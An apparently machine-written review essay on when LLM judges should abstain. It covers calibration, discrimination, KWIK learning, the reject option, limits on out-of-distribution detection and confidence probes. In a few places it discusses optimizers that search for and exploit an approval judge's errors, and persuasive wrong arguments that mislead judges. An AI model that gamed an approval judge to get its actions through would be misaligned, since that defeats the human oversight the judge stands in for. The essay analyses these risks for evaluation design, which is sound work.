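# Language models' knowledge of their own competence, and when LLM judges should abstain

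## What a judge must know in order to decline

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or approve the outputs of a model, often a different one. Developers use LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. For a related job, they train reward models on preference data (records of which outputs people liked better) to give each new output a numerical score, usually for use in training another model. A traditional reward model returns only that score, while an LLM judge can also write out its reasons. *More than a Judge* (2026) draws this contrast in a study of automated grading for software-test reports.

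Some judges have more power than a grader because their verdict replaces a human's approval. When one of these approval judges accepts an answer or an action, the answer is sent or the action goes ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an approval judge in wide use. An automated check reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user, and after repeated blocks the tool goes back to asking the user.

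A judge that can only approve or reject must give a verdict even on a case outside its competence, and that verdict looks like any other. A human reviewer in the same position could say so and find a colleague. The problem is worse when another process is searching for outputs that the judge will approve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an evaluator that sometimes errs is a usable component, but becomes a liability once it has final authority over an optimizer running thousands of iterations, because the optimizer will find its errors and exploit them. A judge's accuracy on an ordinary sample of cases may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases such a search finds.

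One defence is abstention, which means declining to give a verdict and ideally passing the case to someone better placed to judge it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts everything from a flat "I don't know" to an answer with a disclaimer as abstention. For an approval judge, the milder forms may be useless, because if the software downstream reads only the label, it will treat a hedged approval like any other.

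### Three reasons to abstain

A judge may have reason to decline a case when it lacks the knowledge to evaluate it, when informed humans would disagree about it, or when no human could evaluate it. These reasons call for different responses.

The simplest reason for a judge to decline is lack of knowledge. Suppose a judge has to grade an answer about a drug interaction it never learned about, and a pharmacist could settle the matter in a minute. The judge should ask the pharmacist or a stronger judge.

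Disagreement is different because expertise doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement rates of 81% on pairwise comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 66% in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Whether a comment counts as toxic, or a reply as helpful, can depend on how a rater reads the question, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items therefore have several correct ratings. Asking another expert only adds another opinion, so these cases need a report of the split or a ruling from whoever has the authority to choose the standard.

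Some cases are beyond what any human could evaluate. Wen and colleagues include questions whose answers no human or model could know. A judge can also face cases that have an answer no person can check, such as a very long argument by a stronger system. Nobody is better placed to judge such a case, and nobody has an answer key for testing the judge. Adding more judges doesn't solve this. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that judges' scores support only limited inferences about quality, even when everyone agrees on the rating scale, and that no averaging or ensemble method overcomes these limits.

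A single confidence number can hide whether a judge is unsure because people disagree or because it lacks knowledge. A judge that puts the chance that a reply is rude at 50% may have seen hundreds of similar replies and learned that people split evenly over them. Or the reply may be in slang that the judge can't read but that every native speaker would read the same way. The number is the same in both cases, although an expert's opinion would settle only the second.

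*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) expresses this mathematically. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide over the possible labels, and the entropy of that prediction measures its spread. This entropy is the sum of two terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is the disagreement the judge expects within the pool. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's ignorance of where the pool stands, measured by how much one more expert label is expected to reveal. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of one bit. That bit is all disagreement for the familiar kind of reply and all ignorance for the slang, but a system that sends experts the cases with the highest entropy treats both alike.

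Lail tried to pull the two apart with a small regression that learns from existing labels how far to trust the judge. The first test used 500 three-sided dice of known bias, with verbal descriptions that ran from nothing at all to strong hints. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes, so the separation worked. The judge's stated confidence did not. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 for dice with no description and 0.4 for dice with a weak one, although the errors were about the same size. (A die with no description may simply look like a fair die.)

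The second test used ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Adding labels to the 10% of items with the highest estimated ignorance reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest entropy. But a much cruder rule, choosing the items with the fewest labels so far, reduced it by 14.3. The experiment is decent evidence that entropy is the wrong signal for selecting items to label, but it only weakly supports the need for the regression.

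High confidence can mislead as well. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave fact-checking judges four verdicts to choose from: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified the refutation for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96, though the benchmark's label was "conflicting". Across 150 claims with that label, the panel chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7%, and four newer judges, each working alone, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%.

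Xu then asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them said it was for about two thirds of the claims labelled "conflicting" on which they had picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims where picking a side had been correct. So these two judges could often detect the conflict, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. Conflicting evidence is close to disagreement between people, though not the same, and Xu's diagnosis that a single confidence scale can't record why a verdict should be withheld applies to both. The exact rates are less certain than they look because they depend on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, which Xu did not manage to re-audit.

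### Confidence in what?

A model's confidence in an answer it has already been given can differ a lot from its confidence that it could produce one. A model without tools should expect to fail at factoring a 40-digit number, but if given two candidate factors, it may be able to multiply them and become fairly sure whether they are correct. Experimenters call the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct P(True), and its forecast before answering P(IK), for "I know". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) adopts psychology's division of such judgments into those made before, during and after a task. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, covers judgments made both before and after answering. The model first answers a question and gives a confidence score. In a separate conversation, it sees the question again and replies yes or no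 to whether it can answer correctly, so that the reasoning behind its first answer doesn't influence the forecast.

Both kinds of estimate are useful for a judge. A forecast lets the system send a case elsewhere before the judge has worked on it. A confidence estimate made after the verdict can draw on more information, because the attempt may have shown where the difficulty lies.

A model can also predict its own performance accurately without any knowledge of itself. Anyone can guess that more models will get an obscure date wrong than the capital of France. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and also about equally good at predicting Llama's. *Strangers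 to Themselves* (2026) found something similar for behaviour in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24 on the study's measure).

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons could hide real self-knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activations or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a classifier could predict one model's success well by detecting where the other would fail. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better by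 about 5% for facts, and no better for mathematics. The advantage on facts need not come from introspection, because a model can have separate machinery for telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and can answer questions about its knowledge without examining its own activations.

A judge that can estimate only how hard a case is in general can flag the cases everyone gets wrong, but not those where it is weak and another judge or a human is strong. Handing those cases over would do the most good.

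### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

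A hypothetical judge rules on 100 cases, gives 90% confidence to every verdict, and is right on 90 of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct verdict ties with every incorrect one. It cannot choose when to abstain, because its output doesn't distinguish the ten errors from the correct verdicts.

The second judge is right on only 60 cases and wrong on 40. It gives a confidence of 0.99 to each right verdict and 0.95 to each wrong one. It is very overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.4% and an accuracy of 60%. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 0.97 perfectly separates the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

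Two more quantities describe a threshold's effect: coverage, the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. In the notation of *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), s(x) is 1 when the system accepts case x and 0 when it abstains, so coverage is P[s(X) = 1] and selective risk is the average loss given that s(X) = 1. With its threshold at 0.97, the overconfident judge has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of zero. The calibrated judge has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 10% at any threshold up to 0.90, and no coverage above that. Abstaining at random would leave its expected error rate on the remaining cases at 10%.

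Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With that ordering, a judge that is right on a share *a* of all cases could reach 100% accuracy at any coverage up to *a*, and *a*/*c* at a larger coverage *c*. The overconfident judge reaches this limit. At 80% coverage it accepts 60 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones out of 100 cases, so its accuracy is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The calibrated judge stays at 90% accuracy where a perfect ordering would give 100%.

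Rabanser and Papernot also show that recalibration which preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases a model declines at a given coverage. Relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.95 as 0 would make the overconfident judge perfectly calibrated, but it would still decline the same 40 cases. No relabelling can help a judge that gives every case the same score. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but barely changed the distance from a perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder the cases, reduced that distance the most.

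Overconfidence is thus the easier of the two faults to fix. But finding the 0.97 cutoff requires knowing which verdicts were right, and a cutoff that works on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones.

### When a verdict is worth the risk

How sure a judge should be depends on what an error costs. Let a right verdict score +1, a wrong one −L and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of giving a verdict is p − (1 − p)L. That is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the judge should answer only if

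p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold for answering is 0.75 when L = 3 and 0.9 when L = 9. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) sets out his version, which has a fixed penalty for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) express the same rule in terms of credit in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks for a right answer and errors earn nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They also point out that most benchmarks score with L = 0. The threshold is then zero and a guess never lowers the score, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure.

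The rule works only if the judge's stated probabilities are calibrated. At L = 3, the calibrated judge rightly answers every case and scores 90 − 30 = 60. If we take the overconfident judge's probabilities at face value, it also answers every case, but scores 60 − 120 = −60. Raising its threshold to 0.97 brings its score to 60. If L is above 9, the calibrated judge should decline every case, while the overconfident judge still scores 60 with the 0.97 threshold.

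Scoring abstention as zero is a simplification, because a declined case usually goes to someone else. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that the output of the whole system is then what matters, and that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the next decision maker's loss is constant. Suppose the case goes to a human who is right with probability h, whose time costs c, and who is scored the same way. The judge should then rule only if p exceeds h − c/(1 + L). With h = 0.95, c = 0.2 and L = 3, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

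If no human can evaluate a case, however, leaving it undecided scores better by the same arithmetic than passing it to a reviewer who feels obliged to say yes or no. At L = 3, a reviewer who does no better than a coin flip has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, while leaving the case undecided scores zero. For an approval judge, leaving a case undecided means that the action does not go ahead.

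## When theory can guarantee correct refusals

Setting an abstention threshold by how harmful errors are works only if the judge's probabilities are right. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter goal, called KWIK learning, in which the learner must never give a wrong answer. When it can't be sure, it must say "I don't know", and it may do so only a limited number of times. Such learners exist for some problems, and the conditions they need show how far an LLM judge is from a provable guarantee.

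The idea came from reinforcement learning, where a program has to decide what to explore. In one example, an agent travels repeatedly to the same goal by one of three routes and observes the cost of each road it uses. After a first trip on the middle route, which costs 13, an ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly and predict that the other two routes cost 14 each. The agent then always takes the middle route, although the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which road costs the data determine and which are still unknown. It can't yet determine the cost of one road on the top route, so the agent tries that route and finds that it is cheaper.

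### The protocol

The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, H, and an adversary secretly picks the true rule from that set. At each step the adversary also picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must not exceed δ. After an "I don't know", the learner sees the true output, or a noisy version of it. The total number of refusals must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

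Most learning theory assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. KWIK learning doesn't, which makes it attractive for an approval judge, whose cases may come from an optimizer searching for its errors. *Reliable prediction* considers KWIK learning for a system that predicts how a human would answer. The system would output a prediction where it expects to be reliable and otherwise ask the human, whose answer would also serve as new training data.

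### Enumeration, step by step

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If all of them predict the same output for a new input, the learner gives that output. If they disagree, it refuses, sees the correct output and removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

Li and colleagues illustrate it with the example of a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who is who. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six hypotheses, labelled AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. AB means that Ann starts fights and Ben stops them, and the other labels work the same way. Suppose the truth is BA.

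| In the bar | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | Learner's reply | Truth | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | none | "no fight" | no fight | all six |
| Ann | AB, AC | "I don't know" | no fight | BA, BC, CA, CB |
| Ann, Cal | CB | "I don't know" | no fight | BA, BC, CA |
| Ann, Ben | BC | "I don't know" | no fight | BA, CA |
| Ben | BA | "I don't know" | fight | BA |
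| Ben, Cal | BA | "fight" | fight | BA |

The learner can answer the first case before seeing any data, because the peacemaker is present under every hypothesis. It then refuses four times.

The learner could never refuse more than five times. It refuses only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so the true answer rules out at least one of them. The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can refuse at most |H| − 1 times before only the true one remains. With 20 patrons there are 380 hypotheses and at most 379 refusals, whereas a learner that only memorized results might have to see each of about a million possible groups.

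Suppose that Ben starts fights and nobody stops them, which no hypothesis on the list describes. When all three patrons are in the bar, all the hypotheses predict no fight, so the learner does too, and it is wrong. It then observes no fight with Ann alone, none with Ann and Cal, and a fight with Ann and Ben. Only BC fits these three observations, so the learner never refuses again. Whenever Ben and Cal come in together, it wrongly predicts no fight. It can't detect the error, because in this protocol it observes the truth only after a refusal.

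The algorithm can detect that the true rule is outside its set of hypotheses if the observations rule out every hypothesis, but that never happens here. Li and colleagues also require the limit on refusals to hold when the true rule is outside the set, even though they no longer require accuracy in that case. A learner that meets their definition must therefore eventually stop refusing, whether or not it has learned anything true. They left adapting KWIK learning to this case as an open problem.

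### Fewer refusals in exchange for a few mistakes

Even when the true rule is on the list, a learner that refuses whenever it has any doubt can end up refusing almost every input. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example in which exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is bad and the learner has to find it. Every input it hasn't seen could be the bad one, so it may have to refuse 2ⁿ − 1 times. A learner allowed a single mistake need not refuse at all, because it can call every input good until it is wrong once. An approval judge looking for one rare, catastrophic action would face the same choice, but its one mistake would be to approve the action it is supposed to prevent.

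For any finite set H of hypotheses, Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) refusals. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner goes with the majority if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority on a new case, and otherwise refuses. Each refusal eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner refuses at most 1,000 times before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, which enumeration can resolve with fewer than 1,000 further refusals. The total is below 2,000, compared with 999,999 when the learner may make no mistakes. Two permitted mistakes lower the bound to 300, and with 20 the learner can follow the majority every time and never refuse.

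These savings depend on a change to the protocol. Sayedi and colleagues' learner sees the correct answer after every case, including those it answered, but a deployed judge often gets no feedback on an answer it has approved.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact worst-case number of mistakes and refusals combined for any set of yes/no rules and any allowance of mistakes. They also studied the case where the correct answers differ from some rule in the set on up to *l* inputs. If the learner may make fewer than *l* mistakes, there are problems on which an adversary can force it to refuse without limit, even when the set contains only one rule. For example, if there may be one exception and no mistakes are allowed, each new input might be the exception, so the learner has to refuse every time. Refusing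 at random doesn't help. If the set is finite and the learner may make at least *l* mistakes, the number of refusals is again bounded.

This result means that a judge with a nearly correct grading standard can't have both perfect accuracy and a limit on refusals if the standard has even a few exceptions and nobody knows where they are.

### Richer sets of rules

Some infinite sets still have small bounds, mainly where each observation is a number that carries a lot of information. For linear functions of *d* variables without noise, *d* refusals are enough, because the learner can compute all other outputs once it has seen *d* independent inputs. With noise, the bound that Li and colleagues report rises to roughly d³/ε⁴. Even in the simplest case, predicting a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε, noise leads to many refusals. Their algorithm refuses (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times, or about 738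 times for an accuracy of five percentage points and a failure probability of 5%. A judge that had to predict how a pool of people would split over a single reply would face this problem separately for every kind of reply it couldn't relate to others.

Yes/no rules are harder, because no infinite set of them has a finite KWIK bound. Hanneke (2024) proves in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that every infinite set of such rules has an infinite eluder sequence. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) defines this as an endless series of labelled examples in which, at every point, some rule is right on all the examples so far and wrong on the next one. If an adversary presents these examples in order, both answers remain possible at each step, so a learner that must not err has to refuse every time.

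Considering only small networks does not avoid the problem. The eluder dimension measures how long such a sequence can get when a rule's outputs are numbers and small errors don't count. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) reports that this dimension is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, one of the basic units of a neural network. It adds that the measure can be too pessimistic, because a different algorithm does better on that class in decision problems. The result therefore rules out a useful guarantee based on the eluder dimension, but perhaps not one based on other methods.

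An LLM judge fails most of the assumptions behind the KWIK guarantees:

- Nobody knows whether any setting of its weights would give the right verdict on every case, so the truth may not be in the set.
- The set is far too large. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, which is finite, but a bound of that size is useless.
- Training produces one setting of the weights and no record of the others that fit the data equally well. Disagreement among those others is the enumeration algorithm's signal to refuse. An ensemble of five networks samples only five of them, and all five can be wrong together.
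- A refusal may bring no true label, or a label from one member of a divided pool of humans.

### The reject option

Chow's rule gives a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. In the 1970 version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a refusal, so the classifier refuses when its most probable label has a probability below 1 − *c*. This threshold equals the earlier L/(1 + L) when *c* = 1/(1 + L). If the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule that refuses equally often makes fewer errors on average, because switching to another rule would replace accepted cases with ones that are at least as uncertain.

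Because no judge has the true probabilities, selective classification uses a confidence score and a sample of labelled cases instead. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, and the judge makes no errors on 300 labelled cases that score above it. If future cases come from the same source, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate above the threshold is below 1%. The calculation takes more care if the developer uses the same labels to choose the threshold. This guarantee doesn't require the right rule to be in a known set of candidates, and it applies to any model, including a neural network.

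But the 1% is an average over the cases that the source produces, so the errors could all be on one topic. It also doesn't apply to other sources. Suppose 5% of the accepted cases in deployment are of a new kind, on which the judge is confident and wrong half the time. Its error rate above the threshold could then reach about 3.5%, and an optimizer that submitted only the new kind would raise it to 50%. Zhang and Chaudhuri say more generally that it is unclear how to extend such results to a setting where an adversary chooses the examples.

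El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on selective classification, which Zhang and Chaudhuri describe, offers a rule with zero error. Like enumeration, it has the weakness of assuming that a perfect rule is among the candidates.

### Can a system learn to detect unfamiliar cases?

One fix is to put a detector in front of the judge to screen out cases unlike the labelled ones, but the developer has only familiar cases to train it on. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when such a detector can be learned. They call detection learnable for a family of problems if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grows, at a rate that holds for every problem in the family.

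With no restriction on the family, theory can't guarantee correct refusals for any nontrivial set of detectors. One reason is that the familiar and unfamiliar sources can overlap. When an input could come from either, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar cases are, and the training data doesn't show that.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is not learnable even when the sources never produce the same input, under conditions that many ordinary sets of classifiers satisfy. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A judge that reads texts of limited length technically meets that condition, but there are so many possible texts that a guarantee about what happens as data grows without limit has little practical value.

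Their positive results require further assumptions. If the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best possible error both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar one that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

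Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more optimistic results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, partly because they also study a weaker kind of learnability, which doesn't require one sample size to be enough for every problem in the family. Even so, detection isn't learnable just because the sources don't overlap, since any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many familiar distributions. It is learnable if every unfamiliar case is more than some minimum distance τ away from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. Detection is also learnable in the weaker sense if the probability densities are smooth enough.

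The distance assumption is plausible for a photograph of a new kind of object in a new style, but much less so for a judge of arguments or code, where changing one line can make a correct proof invalid. The two versions are close by most measures, and an optimizer searching for errors gains by staying near the cases the judge accepts. A detector also identifies only unfamiliar cases, and the judge may be right about some of those and wrong about familiar ones.

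### How many labels can a judge save?

All these methods depend on true labels, but developers use a judge in the hope of needing fewer of them. They could let the judge score everything and use a small labelled sample to correct its bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that this can save little labelling when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

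A judge's scores need some correction, because even a highly accurate judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Dorner and colleagues point out that this happens on yes/no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional right answers as wrong, so the more questions a model gets right, the lower its score.

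The standard correction takes the judge's average score on a large unlabelled sample and adds the average difference between the true score and the judge's score on the labelled sample. A refined version weights the judge's contribution by how well its scores track the truth. The estimate is unbiased, and Dorner and colleagues prove that for right/wrong scores no other unbiased estimator based on the same scores has a lower variance. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the correction helps at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the correction can save at most half the labels, no matter how many cases the judge scores.

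If the model is right with probability b, the variance of the true score is b(1 − b). Suppose the judge reports a calibrated probability r that the model's answer is right. The variance that remains once r is known is r(1 − r) on average, and the judge's expected rate of disagreement with the truth is exactly twice that, 2r(1 − r) on average. A judge no better than the model has a disagreement rate of at least 1 − b, so the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. As a fraction of the original variance, this is 1/(2b), which is never below one half. For a model with 90% accuracy, the original variance is 0.09 and at least 0.05 remains, so a study that needed 1,000 true labels without a judge would still need about 556 with one.

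The experiments fit the theory. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the conversations of MT-Bench, judges that gave right/wrong scores had a best possible multiplier below 2 in almost every pairing, and often well below it. The exceptions were strong judges evaluating the much weaker Llama-2-7B. In a separate MMLU test, using Llama-3.1-405B's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts consistently improved the multiplier, so the judge's confidence carried useful information. The multiplier still stayed below 2 when the judge evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

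Abstention doesn't remove the need for labels here. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's refusals introduce their own bias if they are related to how well the evaluated model does. For example, a judge that declined the hardest questions would leave out many of the questions on which a better model outperforms a weaker one.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task, as it may be for a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's errors, the maximum multiplier becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the errors could in principle make each true label as useful as twenty. But some true labels are always necessary, and there may be none for questions that no human can evaluate.

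## Experiments that read confidence from a model's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first computing a probability for every possible next token. When a judge answers with a single word or letter, the probability of that answer can be used directly as a confidence score. This score need not match the judge's accuracy, so researchers have had to test whether it does.

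*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Most of the tests used base models, which had only learned to predict text. Even the largest model was far weaker than current models, so the exact scores are out of date, but much of the later work builds on the paper's methods and has found many of the same failures.

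### Multiple choice

When a question listed its options as (A), (B) and (C) and the model replied with a letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out the whole answer. A written answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split between them.

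A model can choose a letter just by comparing the options. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether the models could tell that every listed answer was wrong. Accuracy fell sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. A judge that compares two answers needs this option for cases where both are bad.

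Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Its probabilities had become much too extreme. Dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. At that temperature, a 99% probability for one of two verdicts becomes 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can fix, and today's models go through much more of it.

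### P(True)

For open-ended questions, the model first wrote an answer. A new prompt then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, in effect using the model as an LLM judge of its own answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A).

On answers that people had written for multiple-choice tests, the 52B model was well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder for it to grade. Without graded examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration a lot but helped less with ranking right answers above wrong ones.

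One likely reason is that a wrong option from a test can be plainly wrong, while a model's own wrong answer was plausible enough for the model to write it. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to grade, and larger models were better graders. So a judge's confidence is probably most reliable when the judge grades work weaker than its own, which is also where Dorner and colleagues' limit on saving labels is loosest.

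Showing the model four more of its own answers to the same question clearly improved P(True) on short answers, but helped less on code and worked mathematical solutions. In one example, the question asks for the third president of the United States, and the five samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to say whether "James Monroe" is right. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

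Later results have been less consistent. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tried a similar true/false prompt on Llama and Mistral models, using a version of the MMLU exam without answer options. More accurate models were no better calibrated, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. These results only partly conflict with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who also found poor calibration without graded examples, which Kapoor and colleagues did not give. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, the AUROC of P(True) on MMLU was 0.584 for Llama3-70B and 0.861 for the smaller Qwen3-32B. Because models differ this much, a developer would have to test the particular judge.

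### P(IK) and its transfer to new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. Each model first answered every trivia question 30 times, sampling from its own probabilities. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The researchers then added a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a single number, and trained the whole model to predict the labels.

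The target is a success rate, which can differ from knowledge. If a question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time.

The table gives the AUROC of the 52B model's forecasts after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. GSM8K was in neither training set.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
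|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After trivia-only training, the ranking transferred very well to arithmetic but only weakly to LAMBADA and GSM8K. Calibration transferred worse. The models were mostly underconfident on new tasks, and on LAMBADA they gave low scores to almost everything. On such a task, a judge that kept its threshold from trivia would avoid errors only by declining nearly every case.

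Training on more tasks raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, which means the model ranked unfamiliar cases better, but it also turned the model's underconfidence there into overconfidence. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error for an approval judge, because a threshold set on familiar tasks would let through more errors than its developer expected.

P(IK) also responded to material in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, hints towards the right solution raised P(IK), and hints from unrelated problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer gave lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the model. This is a concern for judges, because the output under review may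 contain a persuasive wrong argument.

### How much training does a confidence predictor need?

Kapoor and colleagues asked how many graded answers such training takes and how much of the model it must change. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. One version left the model unchanged and trained a small network on its final internal features. Another used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights so that the features can change too.

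The small network alone beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but only the versions with LoRA did well on open-ended ones. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Kapoor and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting away from its original predictions, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

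The trained confidence predictions generalized to several kinds of new question. The training data contained almost no social science, but the predictions were about as good there as in other subjects. Models trained with LoRA on multiple-choice questions did nearly as well on open-ended questions as models trained on open-ended questions. They also gave lower confidence than untrained models on questions with no known answer. These results are more encouraging than the P(IK) results, but exam subjects differ less from one another than trivia does from word problems, and Kapoor and colleagues' predictors could see the proposed answer.

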